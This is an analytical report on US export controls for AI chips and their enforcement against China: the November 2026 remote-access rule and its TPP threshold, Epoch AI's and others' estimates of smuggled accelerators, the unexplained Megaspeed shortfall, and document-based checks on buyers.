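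A chip's model name also cannot establish whether it entered China illegally, because it may have arrived before its sale there was banned. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market after the first controls in 2022 and could sell it there legally until late 2023. An A800 that a university buys in 2025 may have entered China lawfully and spent two years in a warehouse or another company's server. Similarly, an A100 may have arrived before the 2022 controls. A serial number and sale date would settle the question.

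For The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found restricted chips or servers going to organisations that the US government had blacklisted for supporting China's military modernisation. Such searches depend on Chinese institutions continuing to publish their contracts. They also reveal little about purchases by private companies, which have no duty to publish their contracts and probably buy far more chips.

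### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can avoid all of these risks by renting accelerators abroad and either using them over the internet or carrying its data there by hand. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to take the finished AI models home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access as one of the easiest ways around the chip controls.

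Until November 2026, many companies considered it legal to rent advanced chips outside China to Chinese companies. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without specifying whether that included a company that only rented the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

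BIS now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited such arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed a bill for this purpose, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Data-centre companies that rented to Chinese customers before November therefore face an unsettled legal risk, even if the chips never left their data centres.

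The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will give companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed on which an H100 scores about 15,800. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned:

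aggregate TPP = sum over all models of (number of chips × TPP of one chip)

The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. About 330 B200s or 2,400 A100s would also reach it. A mix of 500 H100s and 150 B200s exceeds it, with a total of 13.3 million (7.9 million plus 5.4 million).

Data centres that share computing work as a single system count together. Two such sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers provide a combined 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, although neither site exceeds it alone. Law firms' summaries leave unclear whether to add different customers' computing power together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" in the listed countries, but The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s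 at one site, the rentals would exceed the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

The threshold also measures the speed of the chips rather than the amount of computing done. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, although the second customer gets more than 36 times as much computing.

About 750 H100s is less than 0.2% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to xAI, but it is still enough to train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would take about five months.

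If a data centre starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the original sale of the chips was lawful. Companies that already provided this much access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get one. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

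Because the chips stay in their declared place, an inspector cannot tell from site visits, import records or electricity use who is using them remotely. That evidence would have to come from rental contracts, payments and the operator's logs of who used which machines. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary, but an inspector would then have to find out who owned the intermediary or whom it was working for. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

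Remote use would also distort the totals under a treaty that limited each state's computing power. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, a count by location would assign them to Malaysia, and a count by owner might assign them to an American cloud company. China could declare its own chips accurately and completely without including any of them.

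## How many chips have been diverted

Estimates of smuggling count only hardware that entered China, not accelerators that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the most detailed estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing capacity.

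Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so one calculation starts from known cases of diversion and the other from the number of sellers in China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval, so its width depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about the inputs.

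### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sold to a front company | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

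Little of this is proven. Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to the front company and that most continued to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there. Assuming the same mix of chips, the $510 million worth would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not known to be in China. The best-established figure is the 1,776 chips covered by Hao Global's plea deal, which is less than 1% of the total.

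Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations before scaling them up:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

The model includes between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80%, the median adjustment for inaccurate reports, leaves about 153,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all diversion, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

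The detection rate matters more than anything else in this calculation.

| Share detected | Total without discounts | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Both give a median of about 25%, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

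The 25% comes from analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% and 33% respectively. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems right, but the analogy with tax is weak because some tax authorities can estimate what their ordinary checks miss by auditing random samples of returns, and nobody has audited a random sample of exported accelerators.

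Cases also surface late. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on a chip-tracking technology, notes that investigators reconstructed recent diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The Earthmade arrest came years after the alleged shipments, too late for the case to be included in Epoch AI's list. If the $300 million had all been spent on H100 servers at the price in that indictment, the case would add about 8,500 chips to the list, equal to 3% of the computing power already on it.

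A fixed detection rate makes the estimate rise too much when a new case is discovered. Without the Super Micro case, which became public in March 2026, the list would total 141,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by 0.25 would give 564,000. Including the case raises the estimate to 1.13 million. But the indictment showed only that investigators had found more of the chips that had already entered China, which is a reason to raise the detection rate as well as the list. If the rate stays at 25%, every new case adds four times its own size to the estimate, even if the case is mistaken. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse outside China, for example, the undiscounted total would fall by 444,000.

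Using one detection rate for all schemes is also too simple, since a billion-dollar scheme probably leaves more traces than a hundred small ones. Suppose investigators have found every large scheme but only 5% of what small schemes diverted. The small schemes would then have diverted 600,000 H100-equivalents, of which 30,000 have been found, and the total for all schemes would be about 850,000. If investigators have found 25% instead, the total would be about 370,000.

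Serial numbers could give a more direct estimate of the detection rate. If investigators obtained the numbers of 200 chips in China and traced 50 of them to schemes they already knew about, the rate would be about 25%, give or take 6 percentage points. The 200 chips would have to come from large data centres as well as street sellers, which would be difficult to arrange.

### Counting sellers in China

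Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so many sellers advertise. Epoch AI's other calculation uses that market:

smuggled chips per year = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share that passes through vendors

Most of the ranges come from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found about 70 distributors openly advertising the chips and made contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be roughly half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. News reports implied that each distributor sold about 200 chips a year on average, but also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Grunewald and Fist therefore used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per distributor, or about 200 to 12,000 a year.

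The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. The estimate depends far more on the volume per vendor than on the number of vendors. With 75 vendors, the low end of the volume range would imply about 19,000 chips and the high end 1.1 million.

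The width of the range also depends on how the simulation draws the volumes. Drawing a separate volume for each of 75 vendors makes the range for the total too narrow, because high and low values mostly cancel, while drawing one average for all of them makes it enormous. Epoch AI compromises by varying each vendor's volume separately and adding a shock that affects the whole market.

For 2025, it widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in those months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Epoch AI converts this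 to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million worth of them.

Online listings offer a rough check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. At those averages, the listings would total about 98,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, one seller may have run several, and buyers of thousands of chips seldom need a public listing. Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites interviews with eight smuggling networks that each showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order, those deals would cover at least 16,000 H100s.

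For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI takes one random result from each side, averages them with somewhat more weight on diversion, and repeats. The combined interval is narrower than either side's. If both sides have the same standard deviation σ, and ρ measures how far their errors move together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then

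σ of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

With independent errors the average has only 71% of the original spread. With errors that move together, averaging removes nothing.

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion side | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale side | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combined result | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Equal average if errors move together | 615,000 | 205,000 to 1.95 million |

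Epoch AI appears to have treated the errors as independent. Averaging two independent log-normal distributions (bell curves on a scale of ratios) with these medians and intervals, weighted equally, gives a median of about 680,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the published range.

The two sides do share evidence, including five cases that are on both lists. These cover only about 9,300 chips, but their large orders helped set the range for sales per vendor. The Financial Times' billion dollars may include servers from the Super Micro case, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI also bases the 82% partly on the diversion cases, all of which involved middlemen. But the main unknowns, the detection rate on one side and a typical vendor's sales on the other, have little to do with each other. The published interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider, though not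 as wide as the one in the last row of the table.

Averaging can also combine figures that contradict each other. The simulation can pair 200,000 diverted chips with 2 million resold ones and record 1.1 million, although both figures are meant to count the same chips. Epoch AI notes that averaging raises the median too, because both distributions have long upper tails.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. But if its diversion result is roughly log-normal, that result alone leaves about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

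### How the other estimates compare

The working paper for CNAS covers only 2024 and gives a median estimate of about 140,000 diverted chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In addition to vendors, Grunewald and Fist modelled cloud companies that act as fronts. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40% to 99% of them, which gives a range of 4,000 to 990,000 chips. They thought this route probably did not matter much in 2024, and gave a 75% chance that the vendor trade was the only major route. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list both involve companies in Southeast Asia that bought in bulk. If those allegations are true, the cloud route later became more important than the vendor trade.

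Earlier guesses were far lower. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year. At the time, Grunewald and Fist saw an even chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024, and their later median estimate is eleven times that number. They warn that they concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed, so they may have underestimated the difficulties.

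ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents diverted in 2025. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment. ChinaTalk then added the 140,000 chips from 2024, counting each as an H100, for a total of 452,000. But the CNAS model behind the 2024 figure assumed that about a third of those chips were slower A100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, the 140,000 chips equal about 103,000 H100s, so the total should be about 415,000.

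| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, so the two are fairly close for an inspector counting missing chips. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is 54% higher, because it assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more were H100s.

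The agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation, however, because they share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for vendors, and all three relied on much the same newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk added the low ends of the two annual ranges, and then the high ends, to get an interval from 193,500 to about 1.35 million. This assumes that the errors for both years move together, which is the opposite of what Epoch AI assumed about its two sides.

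Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing capacity, while ChinaTalk estimates about a sixth. They differ largely because ChinaTalk also counts about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely. Without those, its estimate would be a quarter.

### Nvidia's denials and the prosecutions

Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 Nvidia servers reached China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had earlier insisted that the company's servers were too big to smuggle, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In 2025 he also said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called some reports "tall tales", according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*.

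On 3 December 2026 Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). He testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, the largest disputed item in the estimates, although Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia had stopped selling to it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A week earlier the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist over concerns about diversion (Shilov, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026). A blacklisting requires less evidence than a conviction, so it does not establish where the 50,000 chips are.

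Nvidia has also argued that smuggled systems make poor data centres because it supports only authorised products. ChinaTalk raises the same doubt about large clusters, but adds that engineers from outside Nvidia may be able to fix the hardware. CNAS's 2023 paper estimated that about 5% of A100s fail each year under heavy use. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would lose about 500 a year and could buy spares from the same sellers. Some buyers have paid about twice the manufacturer's price, so they evidently expected to get the machines working. Nvidia's argument concerns how useful the chips are after they arrive, so it can't be used to estimate how many have arrived.

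The prosecutions are strong evidence that diversion happens at scale, but they cannot establish a total. The Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, according to GZERO Media, and prosecutors can most easily reach schemes that involve someone in the United States. The cases do not show that Nvidia took part, and according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, nobody has accused the company of abetting smuggling. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that US officials believe at least 115,000 chips have reached China. That minimum is about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure of 466,000.

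Public records support only a tiny part of any of these totals. C4ADS found procurement and trade records for about $15 million worth of chips, or around 500 chips at $30,000 each, which is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's count.

### Estimates that may include 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats the firm's claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the firm has not published the number of chips or the mix of models, and offers its own conversion. Counting only the chips' rated power, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s.

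Those numbers may be too high, because a data centre also needs power for cooling and other equipment. At the power per installed chip that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1 million H100s or 720,000 B200s, or 1 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower end of that range is within Epoch AI's interval. If SemiAnalysis meant power for the chips alone, its figure would be at least 2.1 million, well outside the interval. SemiAnalysis's figure may also cover most of 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not. SemiAnalysis says that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but the department has published no figure to compare.

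No public estimate covers 2026 alone, and the evidence on whether diversion fell that year is mixed. Arrests have broken up several large smuggling schemes, which should have reduced the flow. Legal sales could also have reduced demand for smuggled chips, but few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Chinese companies asked to buy 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the orders the US government approved were still marked "not shipped" in November. Chinese buyers who wanted Nvidia's hardware inside China therefore still had a reason to turn to smugglers.

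## Checking buyers' documents and records

Most of the smuggling schemes that prosecutors have described depended on a false document, such as an export filing or a statement about who would use the servers. Sellers and officials can check such documents from a desk, and exporters already do some of this before they sell. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten checks that they think could start within about a year. Five of the ten are desk checks.

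| Desk check | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export papers | Something similar | Low | Not invasive |
| Closer screening of customers | Yes | Medium | Not invasive |
| Independent audit of that screening | Something similar | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Something similar | Low | Not invasive |
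| Auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies | No | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced cheat acting alone could defeat the check, and "medium" means that a sophisticated one could. On-site inspections get a "high" rating, but Avellar and Grunewald consider them too labour-intensive to be routine. The ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on trials. They also judged cost without a formal model, considering money, the burden on companies and the extra work for BIS, and they did not estimate a price for any of the desk checks. Their main point about cost is that BIS has too few resources to do much more itself. They would leave most of the work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation scheme exists yet.

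### Who the buyer is

The buyer writes the end-user statement, which names who will use the chips, where and for what, so a seller who has only that statement cannot tell whether it is true. TrendForce reports that suspects in a Singapore fraud case allegedly misled server suppliers about the end users and then shipped the servers to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that he did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and that his government had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Fortune, 2025).

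The statement still has legal value. Under US rules, a chip designer or server maker is not liable for what a reseller does unless it had "knowledge" of the diversion, and a signed lie helps establish who knew what. BIS also expects sellers to investigate warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs. Sellers may not keep themselves ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

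Company registers and ownership databases are the usual independent check on the buyer's identity. Avellar and Grunewald propose closer screening for high-risk sales, in which the exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, parent companies, main shareholders, directors and site addresses, and compare the names with US lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can do much of this, but its results depend on the quality of its data.

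The lists can be out of date. The Commerce Department added no companies to its Entity List, the main trade blacklist, between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. During those 13 months, it held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A flagged company could therefore have passed a search of the Entity List.

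A buyer's ownership can create a licence requirement even when no party to the sale is on a restricted list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company anywhere in the world needs a licence to receive advanced chips if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A seller who checks only the delivery address would miss this requirement.

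A company's directors can be as hard to identify as its owners. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* reports that Megaspeed's managing director, Alice Huang, left in November 2023. But US agents interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed now says she left that August. Anyone relying on the list of directors would have missed her for about 21 months. The sole officer of Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates gave a newsagent's in rural Victoria as his home address, according to a Reuters report carried in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*. The woman who ran the shop said she was his mother and that he lived in Shanghai.

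Payment records and other companies' filings can reveal what a buyer leaves out. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, according to court documents cited by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 H100s and H200s. Lenovo could see who had paid the deposit, but probably only the banks could see where the money came from. One of Fortune Global's suppliers described it in regulatory filings as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda.

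An independent audit would test whether exporters did this screening. BIS could compare the screening reports with licences and shipment records, and flag any large customer without a report. A buyer could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its orders among several companies, unless the auditors noticed that the companies had the same owner. Screening ends when the chips leave, so it cannot reveal a later resale.

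### What the buyer does

The next check compares the declared use with the customer's ordinary business, as shown in registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. Janford Realtor, the Florida property company accused of exporting A100s, would have failed this check at once. Avellar and Grunewald expect a sophisticated smuggler to set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order, so they would use the check mainly in countries with a low risk of diversion, or alongside other checks.

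Cloud companies are the hardest buyers to check because they rent out accelerators and could plausibly buy almost any number of them. It is therefore more useful to compare the size of a purchase with the company's customers, money and electricity supply.

A cloud company's own records can also help to establish who used the chips. For each customer, an auditor would calculate

computing supplied = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds in use × number of accelerators

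A customer that ran 750 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider writes both the usage logs and the bills, so the auditor would want to compare them with the customer's payments and the site's power use. A customer could also spread its work over several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Their paper predates the November 2026 rule on remote access. Because that rule limits capacity, auditors enforcing it would mainly need to know how many chips each customer could use at once.

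### Where the papers say the chips went

Before each shipment leaves the United States, the exporter, or a freight company acting for it, files the details electronically. BIS and US customs can see these filings, but the public cannot. An auditor would compare the filing with the licence, invoice and purchase order, and then with other companies' records, such as the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log.

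The auditor has to distinguish billing addresses from delivery addresses. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore is large, but TrendForce reports that products delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's sales. Nvidia says many of the buyers are subsidiaries of American customers that take delivery elsewhere, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*.

Tracing every chip through every reseller would involve too many companies and countries, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a random sample. Even with a sample, they think the check is most practical for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. It becomes much weaker after the first sale to a foreign reseller, because US officials may need another government's help to see the reseller's books.

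Records inside China can sometimes help trace diverted servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes tax invoices recording that Sharetronic, a Chinese company, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. That is about $299,000 per server, close to the price of an H100 server. Sharetronic had a reason to keep accurate invoices for the Chinese tax authority, whatever anyone had told the server makers. But it is unclear from the invoices which chips were inside or who had supplied the servers.

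Serial numbers would link the original lists, written by the chip designer and the server maker, to the data-centre operator's inventory. If two operators report the same number, at least one of the entries is wrong. BIS's licence and export records cover quantities shipped over time, and its general record-keeping rule does not require an inventory of what a site holds now. Even an operator that files an inventory could include the serial numbers of chips it has already sold. Those entries would match the original lists, and only checking the chips themselves, either in person or through their cryptographic identities, could show that they are false.

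### Power and floor space

Chips need electricity to run, so an invoice for servers should match the site's power contract. The electricity company or landlord writes that contract and usually has no stake in the chips. Comparing the two documents exposes a buyer that could not power the servers it ordered, as with Flying Tiger's servers in Taiwan. The comparison fails if the landlord takes part in the scheme or the buyer has leased a large site as cover. Meter readings are harder to arrange in advance, but other machines can draw the same power as the missing ones, and chips in storage draw none.

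Floor space is a much weaker test. Ten thousand chips fill about 313 racks in ordinary eight-chip servers, four to a rack, or 139 of Nvidia's densest Blackwell racks, which hold 72 chips each. At three square metres per rack, including aisles, they need between 420 and 940 square metres, which any large data centre could provide. The check is more useful for ruling out an address. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reporters followed Megaspeed's business listings to a data centre, a shopping mall, a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated shop outside Kuala Lumpur.

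### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are the difference between customs records and Nvidia's on-site count, which Bloomberg compared. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data up to November 2025 show 136,000 imported GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. On site, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to 86,000 GPUs, according to the passage that Epoch AI quotes.

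Each of the following explanations would close at least part of the gap without any smuggling.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Chips were in storage, or arrived after Nvidia's count | Dated customs entries, warehouse receipts and a count of the crates |
| Chips were at a site Nvidia did not see | Leases and power contracts of every affiliate |
| Someone else owned the chips | Sale and finance contracts |
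| Servers moved between Malaysia and Indonesia and count as imports twice | Export entries from one country matched to imports in the other |
| The two totals use different units | Model and quantity on each invoice |
| Chips broke and went back | Nvidia's replacement records |

Breakages can account for very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, Megaspeed would have replaced about 600 of 136,000 chips in a year.

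A difference in units could in principle explain the whole gap, but the value of the imports makes this unlikely. Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, so if Megaspeed had 36,000 older chips and 50,000 Blackwell packages, the total would be 86,000 counting packages or 136,000 counting dies. Bloomberg valued the imports at $4.6 billion or more, which is about $53,000 per chip for 86,000 chips and $34,000 for 136,000. An average of $53,000 would be expensive for a mixture of older chips and Blackwells, though networking equipment in the total could explain some of it.

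Ownership is a more serious possibility, since the quoted figure covers "Megaspeed-owned" equipment. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If a financing partner legally owned some of the servers, a count of Megaspeed's property might exclude them even if they were in the same data centre.

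Power contracts would narrow the range. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the data-centre company Bridge reassigned 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site from Megaspeed to another customer. If that figure includes cooling, it would run about 47,000 H100s or 33,000 B200s, so Megaspeed would have needed power elsewhere to run all 86,000 chips. Running the missing 50,000 would take about another 100 megawatts if four-fifths were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes. Contracts for that much power at other sites would make an innocent explanation much more plausible. Finding none would not prove diversion, because the chips could still have been in crates.

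Serial numbers could settle the matter. Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, so those two companies' delivery lists might cover nearly all its chips. Removing the serial numbers that Nvidia catalogued from those lists would identify the remaining chips, which even an accurate total of 86,000 cannot do. Investigators could then ask Megaspeed to produce those chips or the papers for their sale.

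Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, and that Bloomberg's report contained "incorrect insinuations", according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. On 12 November 2026 it said an American law firm would conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could be convincing if the firm published serial numbers and matched them to the suppliers' lists, but a total alone would not be enough, because Megaspeed chose the firm and a year has passed since the period in question.

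Nvidia has likewise said that it found no evidence of diversion. In December 2025 it added that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. C4ADS, however, concludes that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If the ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, sales of advanced chips to Megaspeed would have needed a licence even if every chip were still in Malaysia.

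Neither company's statement accounts for the 50,000 chips. Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed blocked some inspections, which might be one reason Nvidia found nothing. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that US officials carried out an end-use check in Singapore in June 2025 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, but the data centres are in Malaysia and Indonesia.

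That month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying chips, and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International (RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026)). The government's account of the case does not settle this. If the ban covered only the parent's name, a reseller could have filled a subsidiary's order without breaking it.

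Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. American exporters now need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. The finding concerns future risk, and the US government had announced no charges against Megaspeed by then. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed's Indonesian unit is not among them, so screening software that only matches names would not flag it.

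### New reports from operators and exporters

Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would produce the two figures that were missing in the Megaspeed case. Suppose a data centre reports importing 10,000 B200s but draws only 12 megawatts, enough to run about 5,700 of them. Officials would then know to ask about the other 4,300. Customs could check the imports and the electricity company could check the power use, so the operator would find it hard to falsify either figure. Neither check would detect chips that an importer hid from customs and never plugged in.

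The plan has been slow to arrive. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the US government wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the Malaysian government promised tighter rules (Fortune (2025)). More than 20 months later, his successor told parliament that Malaysia still did not know who the importers were.

Exporters will also send BIS reports on licence-free sales to American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other newly controlled countries. According to the National Law Review, each report must give every party and its ultimate parent, the destination, any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They may be the only routine American record of servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, because those shipments need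 no export filing in the United States.

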